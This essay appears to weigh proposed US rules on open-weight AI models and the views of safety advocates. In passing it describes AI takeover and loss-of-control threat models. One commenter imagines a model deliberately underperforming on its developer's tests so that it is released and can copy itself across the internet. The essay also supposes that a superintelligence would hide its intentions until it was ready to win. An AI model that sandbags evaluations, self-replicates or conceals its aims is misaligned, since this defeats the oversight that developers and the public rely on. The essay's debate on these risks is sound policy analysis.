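Liability could be an even bigger obstacle, because developers would be responsible for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If a fault in an AI agent led to 50 harmful incidents a year, a closed developer that repaired it within a month would pay for about four. An open-weight developer could publish a repaired version, but might have to keep paying for incidents caused by old copies, including some that other people have altered. Few small companies could get insurance for that. Open-weight developers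 could accept the SAFE AI Act more easily if it passed responsibility to people who fine-tune a model, as SB 1047 did, but with a much lower spending threshold.

The bill might also take effect too late to restrict the models its supporters worry about. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would start 18 months after passage, or in July 2028 if Congress passed the bill in January 2027. Based on the lag AISI measured, open-weight models could match OpenAI's Astra at hacking between January and April 2027, more than a year before those measures started. An emergency order could stop an American company from publishing such a model only if officials knew about the release in advance.

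### A kill switch for something nobody controls

The AI Kill Switch Act comes closest to a de facto ban on open weights, although its sponsors seem to have had other concerns. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it in July, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face and the government had used export law against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) explains that developers of covered systems would have to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or fully shut them down. The secretary of homeland security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system capable of catastrophic harm.

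Both incidents involved closed models, whose developers could obey such an order. The announcement does not mention open weights or specify how powerful a system must be to be covered. Read literally, nobody who releases a covered model's weights could meet the duty, because the developer gives up the switch on release. Unlike a capability test, the duty would apply even to an open-weight model that turned out to be harmless, if it was powerful enough to be covered.

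Congress could fix this by limiting the duty to copies that the developer controls, as California's legislators did in SB 1047. The Kill Switch Act would then not restrict open release, but it would also do nothing about a dangerous model that people had already downloaded, unless Congress extended the duty to hosting companies.

The political prospects of all these bills are uncertain. In September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that Congress had no timetable for voting on Kennedy's bill or two rival AI bills. Of the three broader proposals, only the SAFE AI Act has formal support from both parties, with one Republican backer.

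### Paying for openness with an antitrust exemption

A regulator can also encourage safe open releases directly. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes what it calls a safe harbour for open weights, which would give the leading AI companies the antitrust exemption they want in order to cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. In return, a company that used the exemption would have to release capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

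The think tank complains that American open releases are voluntary and come one at a time, so developers cannot plan around them and often start with Chinese models. A release schedule would help. It would also change the incentives that make open-source advocates distrust closed companies, because a company that never found any of its models safe enough to publish would have trouble keeping its side of the bargain.

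But the schedule depends on the evaluations, so it has the same problem of expiry. Suppose the companies had to publish each model two years after its first release, and the evaluators used a fixed threshold. Claude Mythos Preview would be due in April 2028. If the evaluators had set the cyber threshold at its level, it and every stronger model after it would fail. The companies could then meet their obligation only with weaker models or with versions without the dangerous skills, and the contract would have to say how capable those versions must be.

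The proposal offers little to independent open-weight developers, who would remain exposed to liability and to changes in the threshold. An antitrust exemption does not help a start-up that has no need to coordinate with competitors. People who fear concentrated power may also object to giving the leading companies legal permission to work together. Limiting that permission to security would reduce the danger, but some competitors rely on distillation to keep up, so the boundary between security and competition would need close supervision.

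### What national rules can do about models published abroad

None of these American rules can stop a foreign company from publishing weights, and a model published in one country is available almost everywhere. If T₁, T₂ and so on are the thresholds of the countries whose developers can build near-frontier models, the limit that matters for what a criminal can download is:

T(world) = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

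A strict American threshold reduces the danger only to the extent that American developers would otherwise release more dangerous models than foreign developers do. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, points out that most of the capable open-weight models are currently Chinese. On that evidence, a US ban would do little for safety now, but it would do more if American developers took the lead, as the think tanks and politicians who want to compete with China hope they will.

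The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers a model on the European market, including foreign ones, and the Commission's guidelines count uploading weights to a public download site as one way of doing so. If a foreign developer clearly excludes Europe, a company that builds the model into a product for Europeans can take on the developer's duties. The Commission can therefore hold someone responsible for commercial use, but it has much less leverage over a developer in Beijing with no European business, and none over a person who downloads the weights in secret.

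Export controls have a similar limit. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that they can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. The June order against Anthropic worked because it treated foreign access to a hosted model as an export, and Anthropic could cut off that access. Nobody can cut off access to weights that people have already downloaded. Advanced chips are a more promising chokepoint because a foreign developer needs them before it has any weights to publish.

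American export rules also generally leave out software that anyone can freely obtain. A Commerce Department rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it exempted open weights. A company that needed a licence to send a model's weights to a customer abroad could therefore have published them without one. The rule also exempted closed models less capable than the best open-weight model. The department dropped the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply.

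Hedlin would rather have the United States compete. He wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models meet standards for performance and safety, with payment only on delivery. Such a programme could reward developers for removing dangerous skills without prohibiting anything, and other countries could copy the methods. Hedlin also thinks it would help negotiations, because a US proposal for joint limits on open weights looks like an attack on China's industry if America has no comparable models. However, subsidising American models would not stop a criminal from choosing a more dangerous Chinese one for its dangerous skills.

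China's own rules therefore matter more for the most dangerous downloadable models than anything Congress is considering. The Chinese government has repeatedly committed itself to open source, for example in its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025, which supports cross-border open-source communities. Its October 2026 proposal to ban exports of AI technology for generating malware is compatible with that commitment if it restricts only dangerous capabilities. The ban's effect would depend on whether Chinese officials treat publishing a model's weights as an export. If they exempt published weights, as the Commerce Department did, Moonshot and Z.AI could still publish the weights of models they were forbidden to sell abroad.

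## Why safety advocates disagree with one another

All three of the broader bills before Congress would let officials block a dangerous model. People who fear an AI catastrophe disagree about whether to push for using that power on open-weight models. A few think even open-weight models that help amateurs make biological weapons might do more good than harm. Others think it is wrong to publish the weights of any sufficiently capable model, and some would rather spend their effort elsewhere.

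### Greenblatt's estimate of the deaths

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, who studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be untrustworthy, asked in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* what would happen if companies published the weights of models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make a biological weapon. Anthropic had just taken precautions with Claude Opus 4 because it feared the model might provide that kind of help.

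He estimates that about 100,000 more people would die each year, on average, than in a world where nobody publishes such models and closed models have good safeguards. The figure therefore covers all open-weight models of this strength together, and one more release would add much less.

Most of the deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like Covid-19, which by his figure killed about 30 million people. He thinks the models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". Those numbers do not quite produce his total:

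30 million × 0.1% = 30,000

To reach 100,000, the added chance would have to be about 0.33 per cent a year, or the average pandemic would have to kill 100 million people. A few very deadly pandemics could bring the average that high, for example if nine in ten killed 30 million people and the tenth killed 730 million. Greenblatt expects rare, very deadly events to account for much of the risk, and he thinks one AI-assisted attack might inspire others, as mass shootings do. His estimate is a reasonable rough figure, but someone who doubts that terrorists could make anything worse than Covid-19 should use a lower one.

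He also values each life at $1 million to $10 million, which puts the cost of 100,000 deaths a year at $100 billion to $1 trillion. To justify that cost, publishing the weights would have to raise economic output by roughly 0.1 to 1 per cent more than offering the same models as a closed service. He doubts that it would, so he would consider the release harmful if open weights had no effect on later dangers.

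### The later risk on the other side

Greenblatt worries most about systems that can do all the intellectual work people do. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 per cent, and the expected death toll from AI, with or without a takeover, at perhaps 20 per cent of humanity. He thinks open-weight models reduce this danger because researchers outside AI companies can freely fine-tune them, examine their internals, and study versions that do not refuse requests. He also thinks they show the public what AI can do, which might make it harder for a small group to use AI in a coup.

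He does not calculate how much open weights would have to reduce the later danger, but his figures allow a rough answer. Let N be the number of deaths expected from later systems, x the share of them that open weights would prevent, and d the number of people who would die each year for Y years because of the release. The release saves lives overall if:

x × N > d × Y

Twenty per cent of eight billion people is 1.6 billion. If 100,000 people died each year for five years, 500,000 would die in total, so x would only have to exceed about 0.03 per cent. Someone who also cares about the generations that would live under AI rule would accept an even smaller x.

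Greenblatt's calculation could also count against releasing the weights. If open weights made the later danger even slightly worse, the release would cause deaths now and more deaths later. Greenblatt accepts that this could happen, since people outside the big companies might use the weights to make AI more capable. He also speculates that open weights could slow progress by reducing the companies' profits. Nobody can measure an effect of 0.03 per cent, so his conclusion depends on a judgement about whether open weights help or hurt on balance.

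His case would also be weaker if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models, or if governments and companies seemed likely to handle the later dangers well. Many people would object on moral grounds too, because those who would die have not agreed to take this risk, and most have never heard of his estimate of the chance of takeover.

### Whether safety research needs the largest models

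One commenter disputed the benefit to research after looking for safety research that used the weights of DeepSeek's large models, V3 and R1, and finding little. Researchers were using much smaller models, such as QwQ, which has 32 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1.

One commenter argues that small models will become able to help bioterrorists later than large ones. The commenter adds that developers can remove biology from small models' training data at less commercial cost, because customers prefer the large models. If this is right, society could get most of the research benefit of open weights without anyone publishing a model near the frontier.

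Greenblatt answered that researchers did use a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, that models of this size could come fairly close to the frontier, and that researchers would move to bigger ones as their tools improved. But he also saw a substantial chance that further open models would hardly matter. Wiblin (2026) reports in *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* that LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, plans to fine-tune open-weight models to quickly test its method for making AI honest. So at least one large safety project wants open-weight models, though it may not need the largest ones.

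Another commenter worried that a dangerous model might deliberately do badly on its developer's tests. The developer would then publish it by mistake, and the model could copy itself across the internet. Greenblatt's figure of 100,000 deaths does not include this possibility, although he accepts that developers can underestimate their models.

He thought there was perhaps a 35 per cent chance that OpenAI's o3, with good elicitation, was already above the biology threshold. When OpenAI cleared gpt-oss for release, it used o3 as the point of comparison, so if o3 was above the threshold, gpt-oss might have been too.

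### What Greenblatt would and would not campaign for

Greenblatt does not campaign for the release of such models, because it would impose "a large tax in blood" in exchange for an uncertain reduction in a future risk. He would consider a company's release of one a "unilateral and aggressive action" unless an impartial and legitimate body, such as a well-informed citizens' assembly, had made the decision.

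But he also thinks people who mainly fear an AI takeover should not campaign against release. He estimates that these models probably reduce the risk of takeover, and that a fight with supporters of open weights would be politically damaging. He does not object to people saying that a release is dangerous, but he advises against lobbying, opinion articles, organising company staff and social media campaigns.

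He does support pressing companies to keep their safety promises, or to explain publicly and honestly why they are weakening them. He wants developers of such models to test them seriously, remove virology from the training data and support better screening of DNA orders.

However, he thinks open release will probably be harmful once models can make AI algorithms improve about 1.5 times as fast, or can survive, copy themselves and adapt without human help. A release would then directly increase the danger that open weights were supposed to reduce. He also opposes releases that would reveal important technical advances to competitors. If researchers largely solved AI misalignment, he might accept the release of very capable models, depending on the danger from biological weapons.

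His line is therefore much higher than the biology thresholds in most companies' safety policies.

### Opposing release early to set a precedent

Some advocates want to oppose open release before it becomes clearly harmful, so that a rule or norm is in place when it does. Open-weight models may match closed ones within months, while a law can take years to pass. Opposition might also be easier before many companies have built their businesses on publishing their best models.

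People may discover a model's abilities long after its release. When Meta published the largest Llama 3.1 model in July 2024, nobody could cheaply turn it into a reasoning model. By February 2025, people could do so with about 1,000 worked examples. A forum commenter concluded that developers should judge an open release partly by the computing power used in training, because tests on release day miss abilities that later methods bring out.

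Greenblatt is not persuaded by the argument from precedent. He does not want advocates to fight over a demand they do not fully believe in when winning might not matter much. He also guesses that companies and governments will mostly not want to publish the weights of models that can speed up AI research or replicate on their own, although a company might do so to weaken its competitors.

Since then, Meta has kept Muse Wonder closed, and Moonshot has removed some hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training data, which suggests that developers can become cautious without a campaign. But Z.AI has published GLM-5.3, which Lambert considers as capable at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview.

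Opposing open weights early can also backfire. If advocates lose, they may set the opposite precedent, because legislators will remember that an attempt to restrict open weights failed. If they exaggerate the danger of a harmless model to win a later rule, they confirm open-source developers' suspicion that they overstate risks. It would be more honest to say that today's model is acceptable and propose a rule that would apply only to later ones.

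### Alexander's case for staying neutral

Scott Alexander also advises safety advocates not to fight open-weight models, for different reasons. In Astral Codex Ten in August 2026, he argued that nobody knows how to align AI yet, so open-weight hobbyists are not disrupting something the big companies have under control. If the companies did solve alignment, their closed models would be about six months ahead of the open ones and could warn people about the danger and help them prepare. He thinks defenders would keep an advantage afterwards.

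His view of misuse by criminals rests on his belief that the public hates preparing for disasters but readily reacts, or overreacts, after one has happened. He cites 9/11 and Covid-19 as examples. He concludes that people should demand action in advance only when the first small disaster would come too late to prompt a useful response.

Takeover by a superintelligent AI meets that test, because such a system would hide its intentions until it was ready to win, and alignment research could take years. Alexander expects criminals to do billions of dollars of damage by hacking with open-weight models and governments to act afterward, so hacking does not meet the test.

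Bioterrorism frightens him more, but he points out that most bioterrorists are incompetent. In Wikipedia's list of attacks, the median death toll for those by non-state groups is zero. He also expects AI to make attacks twice as effective before it makes them 1,000 times as effective, so the first AI-assisted attacks would probably be small.

He thinks a fight over open weights now would use up all of the safety movement's political capital and still fail. He wants advocates to publish their honest predictions and save their effort for dangers that nobody else will deal with. He accepts policies that harm open weights as a side effect, as long as their supporters admit the harm. He says most AI safety organisations are already quietly neutral, and he knows of none that makes opposition to open weights central to its work.

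It can be hard to predict which policies will have that side effect. After a quick read of the AI Kill Switch Act, Mowshowitz concluded that its shutdown duty applies only to hosted models and so exempts open weights. He supports the act, but expects open-source advocates to worry that Congress could later remove the exemption.

### Whether the warnings would come in time

Alexander himself gives the strongest counterargument. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody might attempt an attack while AI was still only slightly helpful. If such attempts happen at an average rate of λ a year and the period lasts w years, the chance of at least one is:

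1 − e^(−λw)

Going from twice as effective to 1,000 times as effective takes about nine doublings. If effectiveness doubles every four months and there is one AI-assisted attempt every two years, those doublings take three years and the chance of a warning in that time is about 78 per cent. If effectiveness doubles every month, they take only nine months and the chance falls to 31 per cent. Alexander replies that AI would also make attacks more frequent. Four times as many attempts would bring the chance back to 78 per cent, but nobody knows whether attempts would rise that much.

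The public learns that AI was misused only if an attempt comes to light and investigators work out that AI helped. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open weight risk stance*, AI companies know from usage data that people are already trying to misuse closed models for cyber and biological attacks. Companies have no such records for downloaded open-weight models, so a failed attack planned with one might look like any other failed attack.

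Greenblatt's estimate also suggests that the worst danger might come without warning. If the added chance of a major pandemic is 0.33 per cent a year, the average wait for one is about 300 years, so decades could pass without a disaster even if his estimate is right. Smaller attacks might be more common, but a government could not conclude from a few quiet years that the risk was low.

Even after a clear warning, people would still have the models they had already downloaded. Alexander's argument is therefore strongest if the models people have when the first disaster happens are still much too weak to cause a catastrophic one.

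The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a partial test of his theory. It led to the AI Kill Switch Act, but by early December Congress had not passed that bill or any of the broader ones. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, visited Congress soon after the attack and told reporters that it had "not really" come up. The White House then exempted open-weight models from its voluntary review. But closed models carried out the attack and nobody died, so a deadly attack with an open-weight model might produce a much stronger reaction.

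Advocates who rely on warnings could at least prepare for them. Mowshowitz relays Dave Kasten's advice that everyone in AI policy needs a "February 2020 checklist", a plan ready for when a crisis begins. For open weights, this could include a draft law with a clear threshold, so that a frightened legislature would have an alternative to banning everything. Preparing the draft would use much less political capital than trying to pass the law now.

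### Mowshowitz's refusal to stay quiet

Mowshowitz thinks people need constant reminders that open-weight frontier models are unsafe, even if they decide to release the models anyway. He says people can disagree about how much capability is too much and whether the risk is worth taking. But he treats the danger itself as a fact, however unpopular a campaign about it would be.

He partly agrees with Alexander's forecast. Unless dangerous abilities arrive very suddenly, he expects people to cause smaller disasters with AI before humanity loses control of it, which would give governments a chance to react. But he doubts they will react seriously until a catastrophe happens or people get hurt, and he thinks the response to the Hugging Face attack supports this. He expects late restrictions to be much harsher than early ones.

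Mowshowitz thinks he and many open-weight enthusiasts talk past each other because most enthusiasts do not believe AI will become much more capable than it is now, so they care about price, privacy and customisation. An OpenAI employee known as roon claimed that nobody can consistently expect human-level AI and support open source. Mowshowitz shares roon's worry but replied that a person can expect very powerful AI and still support open release up to some threshold, which is the conditional position.

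The best objection to Mowshowitz is that developers cannot tell from his warning what to do. He has not said which models are over the danger threshold, and he admits that the threshold turned out higher than he expected. People who keep hearing that frontier models are unsafe, and then see little harm from them, may stop listening. A commenter on Greenblatt's post argued instead that some people should call a release a terrible idea in advance so that they have credibility if things go wrong, and Greenblatt tentatively agreed. This works only if the warnings are specific enough for others to check later.

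Some people who share his worry think the warnings are unnecessary because governments will step in anyway. Mowshowitz quotes Kasten as saying that the US national security establishment will never let private individuals pose threats on the scale of a nation state. That may be true of American developers, but it does not explain how the United States would stop a release in Beijing.

### Losing control of an open model

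Most of this debate is about people who misuse AI, but the February 2026 forum post *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* complains that there is no plan for loss of control in open-weight models. Dario Amodei's nearly 20,000-word essay *The Adolescence of Technology* does not mention open models. The defences it describes, such as training a model to have good values, do not survive an open release.

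Some people would remove a model's safeguards on purpose. In 2023 an anonymous developer set up an AI agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. It did no serious damage, but nobody could stop a similar experiment with a much stronger downloaded model.

The author found that many safety researchers considered loss of control mainly a problem for the leading companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, explained why in an exchange the author quotes. Kokotajlo thought that in 2028 a minor laboratory might publish a model equivalent to a frontier model from February 2027. By then, he expected closed companies and governments to have "an army of superintelligences", which could find terrorists through surveillance and limit the damage from any attack that succeeded.

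The author replies that this plan depends on monitoring AI users worldwide, which no country could set up alone. Few AI leaders are willing to call for that in public, and Amodei warns against mass surveillance even by democracies. The author also points out that models were already showing signs of being able to help with biological weapons in early 2026, when the army of superintelligences did not exist.

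Kokotajlo's side has a better argument about computing power. A terrorist who wants instructions and some help with laboratory errors needs very little computing power. An AI system competing with governments would need to run many copies of itself, and open weights do not supply the chips. The companies with the strongest models also have most of the computing power, and if they keep those models under control, they can use them to defend everyone else. Open weights may therefore matter more for biological attacks than for AI takeover, at least until a model can steal or earn enough computing power to spread by itself.

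The author does not want to regulate open-source AI today and calls open-source software one of humanity's most valuable public goods. The author wants researchers to look for alternatives while there is still time.

### Bengio, Hinton and the campaigns for a halt

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on the methods behind modern AI, and both now warn that AI could lead to catastrophe. But they have spoken very differently about open weights.

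In a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio called open weights "not a black and white thing". He said that they speed up safety research, including his own group's, and help to share power. But once an open-weight model has dangerous abilities, he said, nobody can keep it from people who would misuse it, and some people might want humanity to disappear.

In a spring 2026 interview with Wiblin, Bengio said that a worldwide dictatorship built with AI was probably more likely than loss of control, partly because he now saw a technical way to prevent loss of control. He said someone could still remove the guardrails from a safe system or tell it to fend for itself. His two fears support opposite conclusions about open weights, because publishing a powerful model spreads power but also lets anyone remove its protections.

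Bengio's answer is for countries to share control through a coalition, at first of democracies, that would develop AI safely, promise not to dominate others with it, and share the benefits. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that in September he compared the guardrails he wants to controls on nuclear arms. But countries would have to build the coalition while companies race ahead, and ordinary users would still depend on whoever ran it.

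Hinton has been much stricter. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded for his 2024 prize, he called releasing large models' weights "crazy" because people can fine-tune them to do harm. Balakrishnan and McIntyre report in *AI can’t be slowed down, Hinton says* that he had earlier called for a ban on open-source models and compared publishing big models to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, an electronics chain. The large models published since then have not caused harm on the scale of a nuclear explosion, so the comparison was at least premature.

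Hinton's more recent statements have been about AI in general. In October he joined 400 scientists who called for a global body to contain AI (Constantin, 2026, *'We're creating alien beings'*). He does not appear to have repeated his call for a ban on open models this year, though such a body would have to decide what to do about published weights.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the campaign group PauseAI want to halt all frontier development, and MIRI's draft treaty would rule out new frontier models whether or not developers publish the weights. Neither group appears to have made open weights its main target.

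A halt would stop closed companies from pulling further ahead, so open-weight models below the limit might catch up with the best closed models that remained legal. People who fear being outmatched by a few companies might prefer this to a rule that holds back only open weights. But the limit would deprive everyone of better models, and enforcing it would require close international supervision of chips. One supporter of a worldwide shutdown wrote in a forum discussion that no other plan was nearly as viable, but still expected the shutdown plan to fail.

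### Facts, values and tactics

Some of these disagreements are about facts that research could settle. Anyone could count how many safety papers use the largest open-weight models and how many would have worked with a small one, which would test much of Greenblatt's case. Anthropic wants pre-release tests to determine whether biology favours attackers. Other factual questions are harder, because nobody can run an experiment to find out whether a small attack will come before a large one, or whether open weights change the chance of a takeover by a fraction of a per cent.

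People could agree on all the facts and still disagree about values. Greenblatt would accept a large number of expected deaths now if this makes a later catastrophe less likely. Someone who thinks a company has no right to impose that risk on strangers would object even if the expected benefits outweighed the harms. Alexander thinks open-weight supporters deserve a chance to show that they can defend people without a ban, because he shares their wish to own the AI they depend on. Someone who cares less about ownership will see less reason to take the risk.

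Disagreements about tactics are easy to mistake for disagreements about danger. Greenblatt and Alexander both advise against a campaign, but Greenblatt thinks releases at the first biology threshold probably help on balance, while Alexander expects open weights to cause a disaster that ends open releases. Mowshowitz could accept Alexander's view that a campaign would fail and still want people to say publicly that a release is wrong. An open-source developer who hears no objection from a safety organisation therefore cannot tell whether the organisation approves of the release or is saving its political capital for another issue.
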